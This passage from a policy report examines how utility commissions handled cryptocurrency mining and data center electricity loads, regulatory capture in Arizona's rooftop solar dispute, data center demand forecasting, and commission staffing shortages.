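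Three weeks later, the commission refused a contract for a much larger mine. Ebon International wanted up to 250 MW beside a power plant in Louisa, and opponents said this would increase Kentucky Power's load by about a quarter. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Tariff Filing of Kentucky Power Company* (2023), the utility's estimates of net revenue from the deal ranged from $19 million to $488 million, depending on the assumptions.

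One assumption was that transmission costs would grow 5 percent a year. At the hearing, the utility admitted it had no historical basis for this and that 10 to 15 percent was more accurate. Over ten years, costs rise by 63 percent at 5 percent annual growth and quadruple at 15 percent. The commission could discover the problem because the attorney general, industrial customers and environmental groups had joined the case and challenged the figures.

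Kentucky Power also did not have enough generating capacity for its existing customers in later years. It planned to buy more on the market and said Ebon would cut its use when necessary. But under the contract, Ebon could ignore a request to cut and would only have to repay part of a monthly credit. The commission warned that "missing a single interruption would increase costs to all of Kentucky Power's customers".

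On September 15, 2023, the Kentucky Public Service Commission approved a contract between Kentucky Power and a smaller, 7 MW mine run by Cyber Innovation Group. The mine was too small to do much damage, and the contract required its discount to fall by the cost of any extra capacity. Kentucky Power claimed it had bought no extra capacity for this customer. The commission rejected that claim, ordered the utility to apply the reduction and required annual reports.

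These decisions look consistent because the commission judged all three contracts by tests it had written in 1990 for discounts meant to attract industry. Two of the tests were especially useful for mining. A utility should offer a discount only when it has spare capacity, and the customer should pay at least the additional cost of being served. In Kentucky, an old general rule made the individual decisions much better, although supporters of special contracts say that such contracts avoid the need for general rules.

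In August 2026 the commission approved TeraWulf's contract for a data center at a former aluminum smelter, using an existing 482 MW grid connection. It found that the contract had "adequate protections" for other customers, News From The States reported. TeraWulf must cut its power use if the regional grid operator declares an emergency during peak demand. That avoids the weakness in Ebon's contract, but a different utility negotiated this one, and the reason may be that it had better lawyers.

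### The survey that ended in five weeks

An emergency procedure went much worse for the federal government. Its energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), estimated that mining used somewhere between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the country's electricity, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Bitcoin Miners Are Buying Up Power Plants*. The agency wanted to ask miners where they were and how much power they used.

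The White House budget office approved an emergency survey on January 26, 2024, so that the EIA could skip a process that normally takes several months. The Sierra Club explained that the agency wanted the information to help prevent outages and price spikes the following winter. Rowe (2024) reported in *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* that the survey covered 82 mining companies.

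On February 22, the mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued over the survey. They called its urgency "contrived and self-inflicted", according to Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit, Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024). Rowe (2024) reported in *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash* that a judge delayed the deadline for responses and that the government agreed on March 1 to drop the survey.

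New York's commission had much better evidence of an emergency, because its customers had already received higher bills, while the EIA was worried about a future winter. The two agencies also worked under different laws, which limits the comparison. But the normal process would probably have given the EIA usable data later that year, and the emergency survey gave it none. The EIA also lost a chance to learn how to collect this information from computing companies before AI made the question much more important.

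Texas had more success at the state level. In 2022 its grid operator set up a task force on large flexible loads, including miners, and began reviewing new loads of 75 MW or more under an interim process. A 2023 state law then required large mines to register. The state's 2025 law on large loads uses the same 75 MW threshold, so Texas had at least some practice finding and counting these customers before the AI boom.

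### How long each rule took

| Place | Starting point | First restriction | Main rule or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelan, first boom | Inquiries from miners in 2014 | Moratorium in December 2014 | Still considering a special rate 15 months later |
| Chelan, second boom | Applications in 2017 and early 2018 | Moratorium on March 19, 2018 | Mining rate just over 12 months later |
| New York | Utilities' filing on February 15, 2018 | Temporary rider 36 days later | The same rider, with an adjustment for Massena that July |
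| Québec | Hydro-Québec's filing on June 14, 2018 | Temporary order 4 days later | Decision after ten and a half months |
| Kentucky | Contracts filed in late 2022 | None | Decisions after about ten months each |

These times understate the lag for New York and Québec because they start at a filing, when some miners were already connected. Grant is missing because its timing is less clear, but its rate was about to take effect in March 2019, during the same period as Chelan's.

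Even so, all of these except Chelan's first special rate were faster than a full state proceeding, which usually takes 18 to 30 months. Chelan's rate took well over a year. Québec seems to have handled the tradeoff best. It stopped new commitments almost immediately, then took enough time to change the utility's proposal. New York reached a working rule faster, but it had a simpler problem and a model to copy.

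### What data center rules took from mining

Regulators did pass some lessons on. In June 2018, an environmental group submitted New York's order and Chelan's rate to the Québec board, so the board had both during the hearings. In February 2026, Hydro-Québec argued for a special data center rate in *Nouveau tarif CD applicable aux centres de données* (2026), using the same examples along with Grant's rate and AEP Ohio's tariff. It also cited its own mining rate and called itself a pioneer.

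A separate customer class was the easiest idea to reuse, but classes based on how much electricity a customer uses have remained more useful than classes based on what the customer uses it for. New York's rider can apply to an AI data center as well as a cryptocurrency mine. Québec's 2018 class covered only blockchain, so Hydro-Québec needed a new case for data centers.

Rate classes based on purpose can also be hard to enforce. Hydro-Québec wants to charge data centers about 13 cents per kWh and miners about 19.5 cents. A customer using 10 MW almost continuously would pay about C$5.4 million more a year at the mining rate, which gives miners a good reason to call themselves AI companies. Chelan's staff had already found that they couldn't see what the machines were doing.

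The deposit requirement also carried over, but the deposits got larger. New York asked for two months' bills, while AEP Ohio can ask for half of up to 12 years' minimum charges. A larger deposit makes sense because a utility may have to build much more for a data center, and the equipment is harder to reuse for other customers.

Minimum-payment rules for data centers draw less on experience with mining. New York's order relied on money up front and didn't require miners to keep paying for years. Hydro-Québec based its proposed minimum for data centers on an existing charge for large industrial customers who don't use the capacity they reserve. A data center would have to commit to a ten-year growth schedule and pay C$92.28 for each kilowatt by which its annual peak fell short of 60 percent of the scheduled amount. If it committed to 100 MW for a given year and peaked at 40 MW, it would pay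 about C$1.8 million for that year.

Such a charge makes sense because Hydro-Québec can't easily promise data centers' unused capacity to someone else. In 2025, the larger data centers had permission to use about 660 MW, but their combined peak was only 187 MW. Some are still growing, so this doesn't prove that they asked for too much.

Staff experience is harder to trace. Chelan's staff clearly used lessons from the first mining boom during the second. There is much less evidence that commissions kept a team together after mining faded and then assigned it to data centers. Another regulator can easily find a published tariff years later, but practical knowledge, such as how to spot a false application, can disappear when a few employees leave.

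New York also missed a chance to extend its rule earlier. Rider A covered small municipal utilities, not the big private companies that serve most of the state. In February 2026, almost eight years later, the commission opened its statewide case on large loads and asked the public how to divide their costs. It needed new answers because a single AI data center can use more power than all of Plattsburgh. But it could have settled some basic questions, such as when a customer should pay for equipment in advance, before billions of dollars depended on the answers.

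Québec's own experience hasn't made its data center case quick. Hydro-Québec wanted the new rates to start on November 1, 2026. In October a court struck down the government decrees that supported them, but the utility said it would continue, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026). The Régie de l'énergie's *Liste des pièces du projet R-4333-2026* (2026) shows that the board held hearings in October, scheduled more for December, and had not issued a final decision by November 24.

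The delay is less dangerous than it would have been in 2018, because any new project of 5 MW or more now needs the energy minister's permission to connect. Québec can therefore keep studying without letting in thousands of megawatts on the old terms. Meanwhile, each month of delay saves the existing data centers roughly C$1.3 million at their 2025 level of use, even with the first-year discount Hydro-Québec has proposed.

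## Who supplies the regulator's information? Capture and its limits

Delay can be worth money to the companies a commission regulates, as it is to the data centers waiting for Québec's new rates. A long investigation also gives those companies more time to influence what the commissioners learn and who serves on the commission. Arizona's inquiry into rooftop solar is a good case for judging how much this matters, because it lasted three years and spanned two elections, and the state's largest utility later disclosed what its parent company had spent on those elections.

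### Four ways to influence a commission

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. His reasoning starts from unequal stakes. If a rule moved $50 million a year from two million households to one company, each household would lose $25 a year, too little to justify hiring a lawyer or even reading the proposal. The company could spend $5 million on the case and still gain $45 million in the first year. A longer proceeding costs everyone more, but the households are much more likely to drop out.

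Electricity restructuring doesn't fit this theory neatly. Moot notes in *Economic Theories of Regulation and Electricity Restructuring* that 24 states opened their retail markets even though most utilities initially opposed this. The movement then stopped around 2001, just when utilities had come to support it. Moot, a lawyer for utilities, explains this by what voters could easily see. In the 1990s they saw that power on the open market cost less than they were paying, and in 2001 they saw California's electricity crisis. An investigation can therefore help customers against an industry if it ends in one clear public figure, but probably won't if it ends in thousands of pages.

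Those pages can themselves be a means of influence. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, blames Congress and the courts for not requiring anyone to filter what participants send to federal agencies. A party that leaves out a point may be unable to argue it in court later, so the safest course is to file everything. Wagner explains that the decisions then become hard for anyone but well-informed insiders to follow. Each extra round of comments makes this worse. A company can also withhold the one file that matters, and a long investigation helps with that if the commission uses the time to demand the file.

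Career incentives can also lead to capture. A commissioner who hopes to work for a utility may go easy on it, and a utility can hire the analysts who know its accounts best. A long study creates more opportunities for both. But companies also want to hire people who have shown that they understand the subject, which gives officials a reason to be rigorous. Former regulators don't always side with utilities. In Arizona, two former commissioners joined the solar installer Sunrun in challenging sitting commissioners. Engstrom (2013) describes a subtler process, "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry persuades regulators to think the way it does. Working with a utility's model of its grid for months could have that effect even if no one changes jobs.

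Fear of criticism may influence commissioners more than friendship with the industry. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), Clare Leaver compared state utility commissions and found that those with longer terms of office had more frequent rate reviews and lower household electricity bills. We would expect the opposite if commissioners gradually grew close to the companies they regulate. Leaver argues that officials who worry about their reputations avoid decisions that would make an interest group complain loudly. For example, a utility whose costs are falling is happy with its old rates, so a commission can keep it quiet by not reviewing them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because states with long terms may differ in other ways too. But it suggests that a commission may open an investigation to put off a decision that would draw complaints.

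Companies can spend money on campaigns in the states that elect their utility commissioners. A long investigation makes this problem worse, because an election may replace some of the commissioners before the commission decides the case.

### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone who alleges it should say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, toward what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and that its efforts plausibly caused much of it. A company's success in a case doesn't prove capture, since the company may have been right. In the book's conclusion, Carpenter and Moss write that past claims of capture "have often been greatly exaggerated", because courts, journalists and public comment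 periods offer more protection than critics assume.

Sometimes the evidence of capture is much simpler. In 2021 the Ohio utility FirstEnergy admitted to federal prosecutors that it had paid $4.3 million to the future chair of the state's utility commission in return for his help as a regulator. Nobody has shown anything like that in Arizona.

### Arizona Public Service asks for a solar charge

The number of Arizona Public Service (APS) customers with rooftop solar grew from about 900 in January 2009 to more than 18,000 by June 2013. That spring APS, the state's largest utility, hosted its own technical conference on the costs and benefits of rooftop solar, and 175 people attended. In July it asked the commission for new terms. APS estimated that each solar household shifted about $1,000 a year in costs to other customers, or $18 million in total.

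The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Decision No. 74202* (2013) describes two options that APS offered the commission. Under the first, new solar customers would move to a rate with a charge based on their peak use. Under the second, APS would bill them for all the power they used and credit them at a market price for everything their panels produced. For an average solar household on one common rate, panels were saving $134 a month. The first option would have cut that to $76 and the second to $35.

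Consultants for APS found that rooftop solar mainly saved fuel, while consultants for the solar companies valued it at 22 to 24 cents per kWh and concluded that its benefits exceeded its costs. The commission's staff advised waiting for APS's next full rate case and holding workshops on the value of solar in the meantime.

The commission instead set a provisional monthly charge of 70 cents per kilowatt of panels. It found that solar customers were shifting costs and said that a charge of $3 per kilowatt would be reasonable. At 70 cents, a household with a 7-kilowatt system would pay $4.90 a month instead of $21. The commission also opened the general inquiry its staff wanted, but ordered that the workshops be "based upon the Commission's determination of the presence of a cost shift". The commission had therefore answered one of the inquiry's main questions before it began, and nobody had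 cross-examined a witness on that question because no party had asked for a hearing.

The inquiry stalled after two workshops in 2014. In April 2015 Arizona Public Service (APS) asked for the full $3. Its *Motion to Reset* (2015) relied "entirely on the findings and conclusions" of the 2013 decision and warned that the total cost shift would reach about $800 million by mid-2017. APS reached that figure by counting 20 years of costs for each solar household, at $804 a year. This assumed that regulators would leave those households' terms unchanged for two decades. That looked like an exaggeration in 2015, but the commission later promised existing customers almost exactly that.

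In this case the utility used a provisional finding to ask for a charge more than four times as high before the commission had finished studying what solar was worth, although people who favor provisional rules expect experience to correct those rules.

### The 2014 election

Between the two requests, voters elected two new commissioners, Tom Forese and Doug Little. Two outside groups reported spending $3.2 million to help them but refused to name their donors, according to the Arizona Daily Star. APS would neither confirm nor deny that it was the source.

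In September 2015 Sunrun and the two former commissioners asked Forese and Little to withdraw from the case on the $3 charge, arguing that people generally believed APS was behind the money. They also asked a third commissioner, Bob Stump, to withdraw because he had criticized rooftop solar. All three refused, and Forese and Little denied any bias.

Another commissioner, Bob Burns, kept asking APS about its spending. In an August 2016 letter, Burns (2016) complained that the company had refused to answer him for nearly two years. Utility Dive reported that he subpoenaed its financial records, but the commission voted to let APS not comply. In March 2019, after commissioners had asked again, Arizona Public Service (2019) disclosed that its parent company, Pinnacle West, had given $10.7 million to organizations that took part in the 2014 commission election and $4.2 million to those that took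 part in the 2016 election.

| Allegation | What is known |
|---|---|
| APS was behind the spending for Forese and Little | Its parent gave nearly $5.9 million to one of the two groups that had reported the $3.2 million, and $3.5 million to the other. |
| Forese and Little took money from APS | Nobody has shown this. They ran under a state program that barred them from taking corporate money, and Utility Dive corrected an article that had confused outside spending with gifts to the candidates. |
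| Customers paid for it | APS says the money came from the company's earnings and not from customer rates. |
| The spending broke the law | The FBI investigated and a grand jury issued subpoenas, but neither the FBI nor APS said which possible violations were involved, KNAU reported. |
| The spending decided how the commissioners voted | Nobody has proved this. |

The company's point about earnings is correct in accounting terms, since APS didn't add the cost to customers' bills. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a utility's earnings come mostly from the rates the commission sets.

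Solar companies spent money on elections too. A spokesman for the utility's side described its 2016 campaign as a response to a "multimillion dollar spending blitz by SolarCity", according to a column in the Arizona Daily Star. Heavy spending by both sides may partly cancel out, but nobody spends on behalf of households without solar panels.

### The utilities have to wait

APS dropped its request on September 25, 2015, and asked for a study of what it costs to serve solar customers. Solar companies objected that such a study would leave out the benefits. On October 20 the commission closed the fee case and ordered a hearing on both the cost and the value of rooftop solar. Any new charge would have to come through a full rate case, pv magazine reported.

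For the next year, utilities had to wait for the study. In August 2016 the commission told UNS, a smaller utility with 93,000 electric customers, not to change net metering or introduce special charges for solar customers until the results were in. A lawyer for the solar companies called the decision "a win for the process", according to pv magazine's *Arizona regulators preserve net metering in UNS case*.

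Witnesses testified between April and June 2016, this time with cross-examination, and the Arizona Corporation Commission voted 4-1 that December. The utilities had shown the other parties the inputs to their cost studies but had not let them run the proprietary models, so nobody else could test how different assumptions would change the results. In *Decision No. 75859* (2017), the commission therefore refused to approve any particular method of calculating the costs and ordered utilities to provide working spreadsheets in later rate cases. The spreadsheet requirement, which came out of the long hearing, is a direct remedy for information capture.

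The utilities won on most of the other big questions. The commission ended net metering for future customers. It refused to count 20 or 30 years of benefits because it considered forecasts that long "inherently speculative", and it left out wider gains such as local economic development. It also declared solar customers a separate class, although its staff had advised leaving that to individual rate cases. Burns dissented, partly because he thought the commission shouldn't assign zero value to a benefit just because nobody could measure it yet.

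The commission set the new credit for exported power much higher than the utilities wanted. It based the credit on what each utility had paid for large-scale solar over the previous five years, and limited decreases to 10 percent a year. Utility Dive reported that APS's figures implied a starting credit of about 11.4 cents per kWh, compared with a retail price of 12.2 cents. The utilities had argued that new large-scale solar cost only about 3 cents.

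An argument at the final meeting determined whether new customers could keep their starting credit for 10 years or 20. A lawyer for the solar companies suggested that a rival solar group was too dependent on APS's business, and one commissioner reprimanded him. Another, Forese, who had the deciding vote, said that the lawyer's comments "got me from 20 [years] down to 10". If the credit falls by the full 10 percent every year, a customer who starts at 11.4 cents will drop to about 4 cents when the 10 years end.

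### Did the study restrain APS or help it?

The study delayed APS and softened the result. APS didn't get its $3 charge in 2015, and the new credit started close to the retail price. Existing customers could keep net metering for 20 years, but this was hardly a defeat for APS, which had proposed in 2013 to protect them for up to 20 years.

But the study also helped APS for years, because once the commission had formally decided that solar customers were a separate class, APS could more easily argue for charging them differently. Its next rate settlement included a grid access fee for solar customers, according to PV Tech's *Arizona Public Service and solar industry reach long-anticipated rate case settlement*. The commission later approved another charge that applied only to solar customers. Kris Mayes, the state's attorney general and a former chair of the commission, asked the commission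 to reconsider in the *State of Arizona's Application for Rehearing of Decision No. 79293* (2024).

An appeals court eventually ruled against that charge. According to PV Tech, the court found that APS's work was not the cost analysis the commission had asked for. The commission had acknowledged that APS "does not truly provide additional services" to solar customers. Its 2017 decision had said that any special treatment should rest on "a fully vetted cost of service analysis". So the study helped APS make its argument but also set a standard of evidence that APS later failed to meet.

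By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case for capture in Arizona is incomplete. APS's parent spent money to influence who sat on the commission. But the commission had found a cost shift in 2013, before Forese and Little were elected, and the state office that represents household consumers had supported charging new solar customers. California's commission later concluded, after a much longer study, that its own full retail credit was far too generous. It is therefore hard to argue that ending the credit went against the public interest. The campaign money may have mattered more for the closer decisions, such as the separate class and the 10-year limit, but nobody has shown that it did.

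The secrecy itself did harm. While the commission was trying to work out what solar was worth, the parties were fighting over whether some commissioners were biased. The public did not learn how much Pinnacle West had spent until more than two years after the commission ended net metering. If Arizona had required disclosure before the hearings, everyone could have judged the commissioners' impartiality on the facts.

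### Who forecasts data center demand?

The key facts in the Arizona case were what it cost to serve a solar home and what its power was worth. For data centers, the key facts are how much power they will use and when, and commissions mostly get those figures from utilities. North Carolina's commission, for example, doesn't produce its own forecast. Duke Energy, the state's main utility, submits one as part of its long-range plan. The latest forecast projects that economic growth will add 47,331 gigawatt-hours of demand by 2036, according to WFDD's *NC energy experts push for transparency in data center development*. That is about what a 5.4 GW load would use in a year running constantly.

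Utilities have good reasons to forecast high demand, and even an honest one may prefer the higher of two plausible forecasts. Suppose a utility expects 500 MW of demand that never arrives and builds a $1 billion power plant to serve it, funding half with shareholders' money. If the commission lets shareholders earn 10 percent on their half, they make $50 million in the first year from a plant nobody needs. If the utility had forecast too little, it would have earned nothing extra and taken the blame for any shortage.

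Data center customers know their plans better than the utility does, but nondisclosure agreements hide many of those plans from the public, and duplicate requests inflate the total power requested. Jeremy Fisher of the Sierra Club told North Carolina's commissioners that, according to an analysis of 23 utilities, the data centers those utilities were considering would need as much electricity as the country now generates.

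Utilities reply that only they have the data. They receive the applications, know which lines have room, and can see whether a developer has paid a deposit or bought equipment. An outside forecaster who ignored this information would probably do worse. These are good reasons for utilities to prepare the first forecast, but they don't justify leaving it unchecked. A consumer advocate could review it under a protective agreement, as with special contracts. Such checks found errors in Kentucky Power's cost estimates and AEP Ohio's forecast.

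### What a second opinion costs

Consumer advocates seem to influence rate decisions. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller studied more than two decades of state rate cases in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014). They found that commissions in states with a consumer advocate allowed utilities a return on shareholders' money that was, on average, a little under half a percentage point lower. States that set up advocates may already have been tougher on utilities, so the advocates may not account for the whole difference. But even a small effect would save customers much more than an advocate's office costs.

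The groups that represent utility customers can be small. Wisconsin has no state advocate for them, so a nonprofit, the Citizens Utility Board, does the work with six employees and about $1 million a year, E&E News reported. In 2025 the state's largest utility got approval for two gas plants costing $1.5 billion, largely to serve data centers. It then proposed another 3 GW of generating capacity, while a transmission company planned about $2 billion of power lines for two data center projects. If shareholders supply half the cost of the two gas plants, cutting their return by 0.4 percentage points would save customers $3 million a year, about three times the board's annual budget.

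The board gets about a penny from each bill the state's private utilities send. At a dime a bill, it would have about $10 million, more than the consumer advocates in Maryland or Ohio, whose budgets are about $8 million and $6.7 million. Ohio's advocate estimates that her office has saved customers $1 billion in five years. The office would have paid for itself even if the true figure were a twentieth of that.

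Funding an advocate's office doesn't guarantee its independence, because politicians can cut its budget. Ohio's legislators and governor cut funding for the state advocate's office by almost half in 2011, and its budget is still below the earlier level. A fixed charge on bills gives an advocate some protection, though legislators can change the charge too. Long investigations add to the strain, because an office with six employees has to follow every round of filings while handling its ordinary rate cases.

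Disclosure rules are a cheaper way to inform regulators. Georgia Power files a quarterly report on how many data centers are seeking service and how much power they want. Jeffrey Bower, a consultant who testified in North Carolina, said this lets the commission see which projects join or leave, and why. Even the data center industry's representative wanted the main assumptions and sources behind forecasts made public. But Georgia's commission had these reports and still approved about 10 GW of new capacity, mostly for expected data centers. Disclosure is much more useful when someone has the time and expertise to challenge the numbers.

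An independent forecast can reveal errors that no single utility can see. A forecaster who starts with how many AI chips manufacturers can produce, as BloombergNEF did, can estimate how much data center demand is possible nationwide. If utilities' forecasts add up to far more than that, some of the projects must be duplicates or will never be built. But a commission can't use this method to identify which ones, or to determine whether a particular substation will be needed.

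An outside forecaster needs the utility's data. Arizona's commission considered a similar problem in 2016, when Vote Solar wanted an independent expert to prepare the cost studies. It decided this wasn't necessary yet and ordered utilities to share models that everyone could run. A commission could do the same with demand forecasts by requiring a working spreadsheet, with customers' names replaced by codes. Its staff, the consumer advocate and the outside forecaster could then remove the projects without a signed contract and see how many of the proposed power plants the utility would still need.

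## Can commissions learn enough with the staff they have?

A demand forecast in a working spreadsheet helps a commission only if someone there has the time and skill to test it. Many commissions were short of such staff before data centers arrived. The data center work comes on top of more filings, bigger rate cases and, in some states, tighter deadlines.

### The skills a data center rule requires

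To write a sound rule, a commission's staff have to judge a demand forecast, check a utility's study of its grid, divide costs among customers, and work out how much collateral a long contract needs. They also have to know how quickly a data center's power use can swing and whether it will switch to backup generators when the grid's voltage dips.

Commissions are strongest at checking accounts and dividing costs, because they do both in ordinary rate cases. In August 2026, staff at Wisconsin's commission supported a rate increase of $30.8 million over two years for the utility Wisconsin Public Service, about one-fifth of what it wanted, according to S&P Global's *Commission staff supports a fraction of Wisconsin Public Service's rate request* (2026). The commissioners still had to decide, but they had a detailed alternative to the utility's figure.

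Data centers make even this familiar work harder. The State of Maine (2026) asked its utility commission how existing rates divide "embedded" costs, which are already on the utility's books, and "marginal" costs, which a new customer adds. Suppose a grid costs $500 million a year and serves 5,000 MW, and a 250 MW data center needs new lines costing another $60 million a year. The data center would owe about $27 million a year if it paid an average share of the new total, but $60 million if it paid for what it added. Staff have to choose between these methods or combine them, and defend the choice against well-paid experts.

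A rule can also become too elaborate for anyone to check. Joseph Sullivan, vice chair of Minnesota's commission, which has only about 50 employees, raised this concern about data center cost allocation in an interview with Howland (2026), in *Utilities should consider ‘taking a breather’ from rate cases*.

Commissions are weaker in forecasting, power system modeling and finance. *The People Element*, a report for RMI (Ciulla, Cross-Call and colleagues 2022), listed all three among the skills that commissions newly needed, and added that few government agencies could keep every such skill in-house. The report was about clean energy and predated the AI boom, so it didn't discuss computing loads. In May 2026, NARUC expanded its online library on growing demand because state regulators increasingly wanted to learn about large loads, "particularly data centers" (NARUC 2026).

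### How many people commissions have

State commissions together have about 8,000 full-time employees and spend about $1.4 billion a year, according to Ciulla and colleagues. Half of the commissions have 98 employees or fewer. Investor-owned electric utilities took in $230 billion in 2019, so the commissions spent about 60 cents for every $100 of utility revenue. Some of that went to regulating water, telephone and other companies.

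The smallest commissions include Rhode Island's, with 10 employees, and Utah's, with 15, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *8,126 Staff*. These counts can understate a state's expertise, because some states employ their analysts in other agencies. Minnesota's commerce department, for example, employs the experts who testify for the public in the commission's cases. But Montana's commission, which had to question NorthWestern Energy about its data center plans, had just 44 positions in late 2025, according to the Montana Legislature (2025), and three people had recently left.

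Maryland has the best recent figures on workload. Its commission held 258 hearings in 2025, up from 156 in 2019, and received 10,773 filings, up from 4,488, according to the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Fiscal Year 2027 Operating Budget Response* (2026). At the end of 2025 it had 24 vacancies, about 15 percent of its positions. Candidates reported that utilities, private companies and federal agencies had offered them $20,000 to $40,000 more than the commission did.

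In the *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026), the legislature's staff at the Maryland Department of Legislative Services recommended cutting $704,828 because the commission had more vacant posts than its budget assumed. The commission replied that the cut would make those posts harder to fill.

New York's Department of Public Service, which does the commission's staff work, had 462 full-time employees in January 2023, down from a peak of more than 700 in the 1990s. *New York's Energy Transition Faces a Staffing Shortage* (Kinniburgh, 2024) reported that major rate cases, which used to take 11 months, were taking 16 on average. Understaffing may not be the only cause, since the number of parties in these cases had nearly doubled in a decade and public comments had risen more than tenfold. A spokesman said the department had enough staff for its core mission.

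The state has since tried to rebuild the department's staff. The governor's 2025 budget proposed a workforce of 628, which meant hiring 120 people while 70 left, according to *Department of Public Service* (2025), a summary by PEF, a union of state employees. Almost one in five employees would then be new, and the department has to publish a whitepaper on large loads by February 2027.

Washington's commission used 184 of the 214 staff-years budgeted for fiscal 2026, the year the state's study began, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management's *Utilities and Transportation Commission* (2026). The state with the best case for studying first therefore left about a seventh of its planned staff time unused.

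In August 2025, Oklahoma's Public Utility Division was at least four employees short and expected 11 cases to overlap, according to OK Energy Today's *Regulator worried about growing number of rate cases before Corporation Commission*. The same division had researched data center demand for the commissioners that June, according to OK Energy Today's *What Oklahoma regulators should do to handle jump in electricity demands* (2025). Staff are likely to postpone research when rate cases have a legal deadline and the research doesn't.

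Maine shows that a small commission can grow. By 2024 it had 14 analysts in its electric and gas division, up from six a few years earlier, and 15 lawyers, up from 10 in 2019. The charge that pays for the commission rose by nearly half between 2019 and 2023, to $11.3 million. Most of the new work involved connecting solar projects and modernizing the grid, but some of the skills staff used for it should carry over to work on data centers.

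The Federation of American Scientists calls commissions "consistently outgunned" by utilities, which have more data, more specialists and money for custom analysis. The federation and RMI both want commissions to promote clean energy, and a commission asking for money has a reason to stress its shortages. The Maryland figures are harder to dismiss because the legislative analysts who proposed the cut reported the same vacancies.

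### Do better-informed regulators decide differently?

Fremeth and Holburn, two of the economists who studied consumer advocates, also tested whether a commission's knowledge affects its decisions (*Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs*, 2012). They start from the rule that a commission must base its orders on evidence. A commission that knows little about a utility will find it hard to prove that rates are too high, or to disprove the utility's claim that they are too low, so it will tend to approve what the utility asks for and leave everything else unchanged.

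In one example, a whistleblower in Duke Energy's accounting department said the company underreported its regulated income by $124 million between 1998 and 2000. North Carolina's commission didn't notice for almost three years, until the employee came forward.

To test the idea, Fremeth and Holburn collected rate decisions for 190 investor-owned utilities in 48 states from 1980 to 2000, including 947 increases and 218 decreases. For each utility in each year, they estimated the chance of an increase, a decrease or no change. They couldn't observe what regulators knew, so they used substitutes such as the commissioners' average time in office and the number of commission staff per resident. They also allowed for interest rates, fuel costs, new investment, and lasting differences between states and between utilities.

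In a typical year, a utility had a 24 percent chance of a rate increase and a 5 percent chance of a decrease. When commissioners had served about 2.8 years longer than the average of 3.9 years, the chance of an increase was 2.3 percentage points lower and the chance of a decrease 1.9 points higher. A comparable increase in staff raised the chance of a rate decrease by 1.2 points and had no clear effect on rate increases.

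In a state of 5 million people, that step means adding about 220 employees, which would more than double the average staff. If the state has four utilities, it would get one additional rate cut roughly every 20 years. The median cut in the data was $15 million a year, while 220 employees would cost about $32 million a year at Maryland's current cost per employee. Inflation narrows the gap but doesn't close it, so additional rate cuts alone wouldn't justify hiring on that scale.

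The study probably understates how much staff matter, though. It measures how often rates changed but not by how much, so it would miss what Wisconsin's staff did in August if the commission grants a small increase instead of a large one. The staff count also includes people who regulate telephones or railroads, which makes any effect on electricity harder to detect.

The result for staff is also statistically weaker than the one for commissioners' experience. Fremeth and Holburn used one-sided tests, which are easier to pass than the more common two-sided tests. With a two-sided test, the link between experience and rate cuts would still be statistically significant, but the link between staff and rate cuts would narrowly miss the usual threshold.

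In an analysis they call preliminary, Fremeth and Holburn found that commissioners' experience had less effect on rate cuts where industrial customers were stronger. This fits their view that experienced commissioners and watchful customers partly substitute for each other as sources of information. If experience mattered because long-serving commissioners grow too close to organized customers, its effect should have been largest where industrial customers were strongest.

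The study's main limit for data centers is that it covers decisions and companies commissioners already know. A commissioner with seven years of rate cases has learned to recognize an inflated cost, but not necessarily an inflated forecast of computing demand. Fewer rate increases aren't always better for customers either, since a utility needs enough money to maintain its grid. Still, the study gives states a reason to avoid replacing experienced commissioners in the middle of an investigation.

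### Hiring, borrowing and sharing expertise

A commission can add expertise in several ways, with different costs and different risks of dependence. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | Speed | Cost | Does the knowledge stay? | Whom the commission depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Months to more than a year for each post | About $147,000 a year per position in Maryland | Yes, until the person leaves | Legislators who approve the budget |
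| Consultants | Weeks or months, if money is available | $1.9 million in Maryland's 2027 budget | Only what they write down or teach | Firms that may also want work from utilities |
| National laboratories | Slow to arrange, quick once a program exists | Little, if the federal government pays | Published models stay, visiting experts leave | Federal budgets and priorities |
| NARUC | Days | Mostly staff time | General lessons stay | Other commissions and the experts NARUC invites |
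| Model tariffs | Weeks to copy | Very little | The text stays, but the reasons may not | The state that wrote the original |
| Fees on applicants | Quick once a law or rule allows them | Developers pay | Depends on what the money buys | A steady supply of applications |

Permanent staff are the best choice for long-term work, but hiring them is slow. In early 2025, the Maryland Public Service Commission reported that it had filled two of 33 positions, most of which it had advertised before the end of 2024. Commissions can also easily lose the employees they train. John Howard, a former chair of New York's commission, told Kinniburgh that after a few years "they're worth more in the marketplace". Utilities are among the employers competing to hire them.

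A commission can also lose its specialist team. Colorado's commission had a research unit for emerging issues that usually employed four people. Federal stimulus money raised that to about eight in 2009 and 2010, but by the end of 2019 the unit had no staff, according to Ciulla and colleagues. The state later started rebuilding it. Expertise from the cryptocurrency mining boom may have disappeared in the same way.

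Consultants are faster, and a small commission can use them well. In 2019, Rhode Island commissioner Abigail Anthony drafted principles for utilities' performance incentives in about four months with two employees and an independent consultant. The commission adopted a final version in May 2020 after two rounds of public input, and it kept the knowledge because the purpose of the project was to put it in writing.

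Many commissions can't afford to hire outside consultants for this work. Until 2021, Colorado's budget for them was 0.15 percent of $16 million, or $24,000, which wouldn't pay for much of a grid study. Maryland's $1.9 million would pay for far more, but the same money could instead fund about 13 permanent positions. A commission that hires consultants should require them to hand over working models and train its staff to update the models. Nevada had its consultants' spreadsheets in 2015 but didn't update them with the new solar price.

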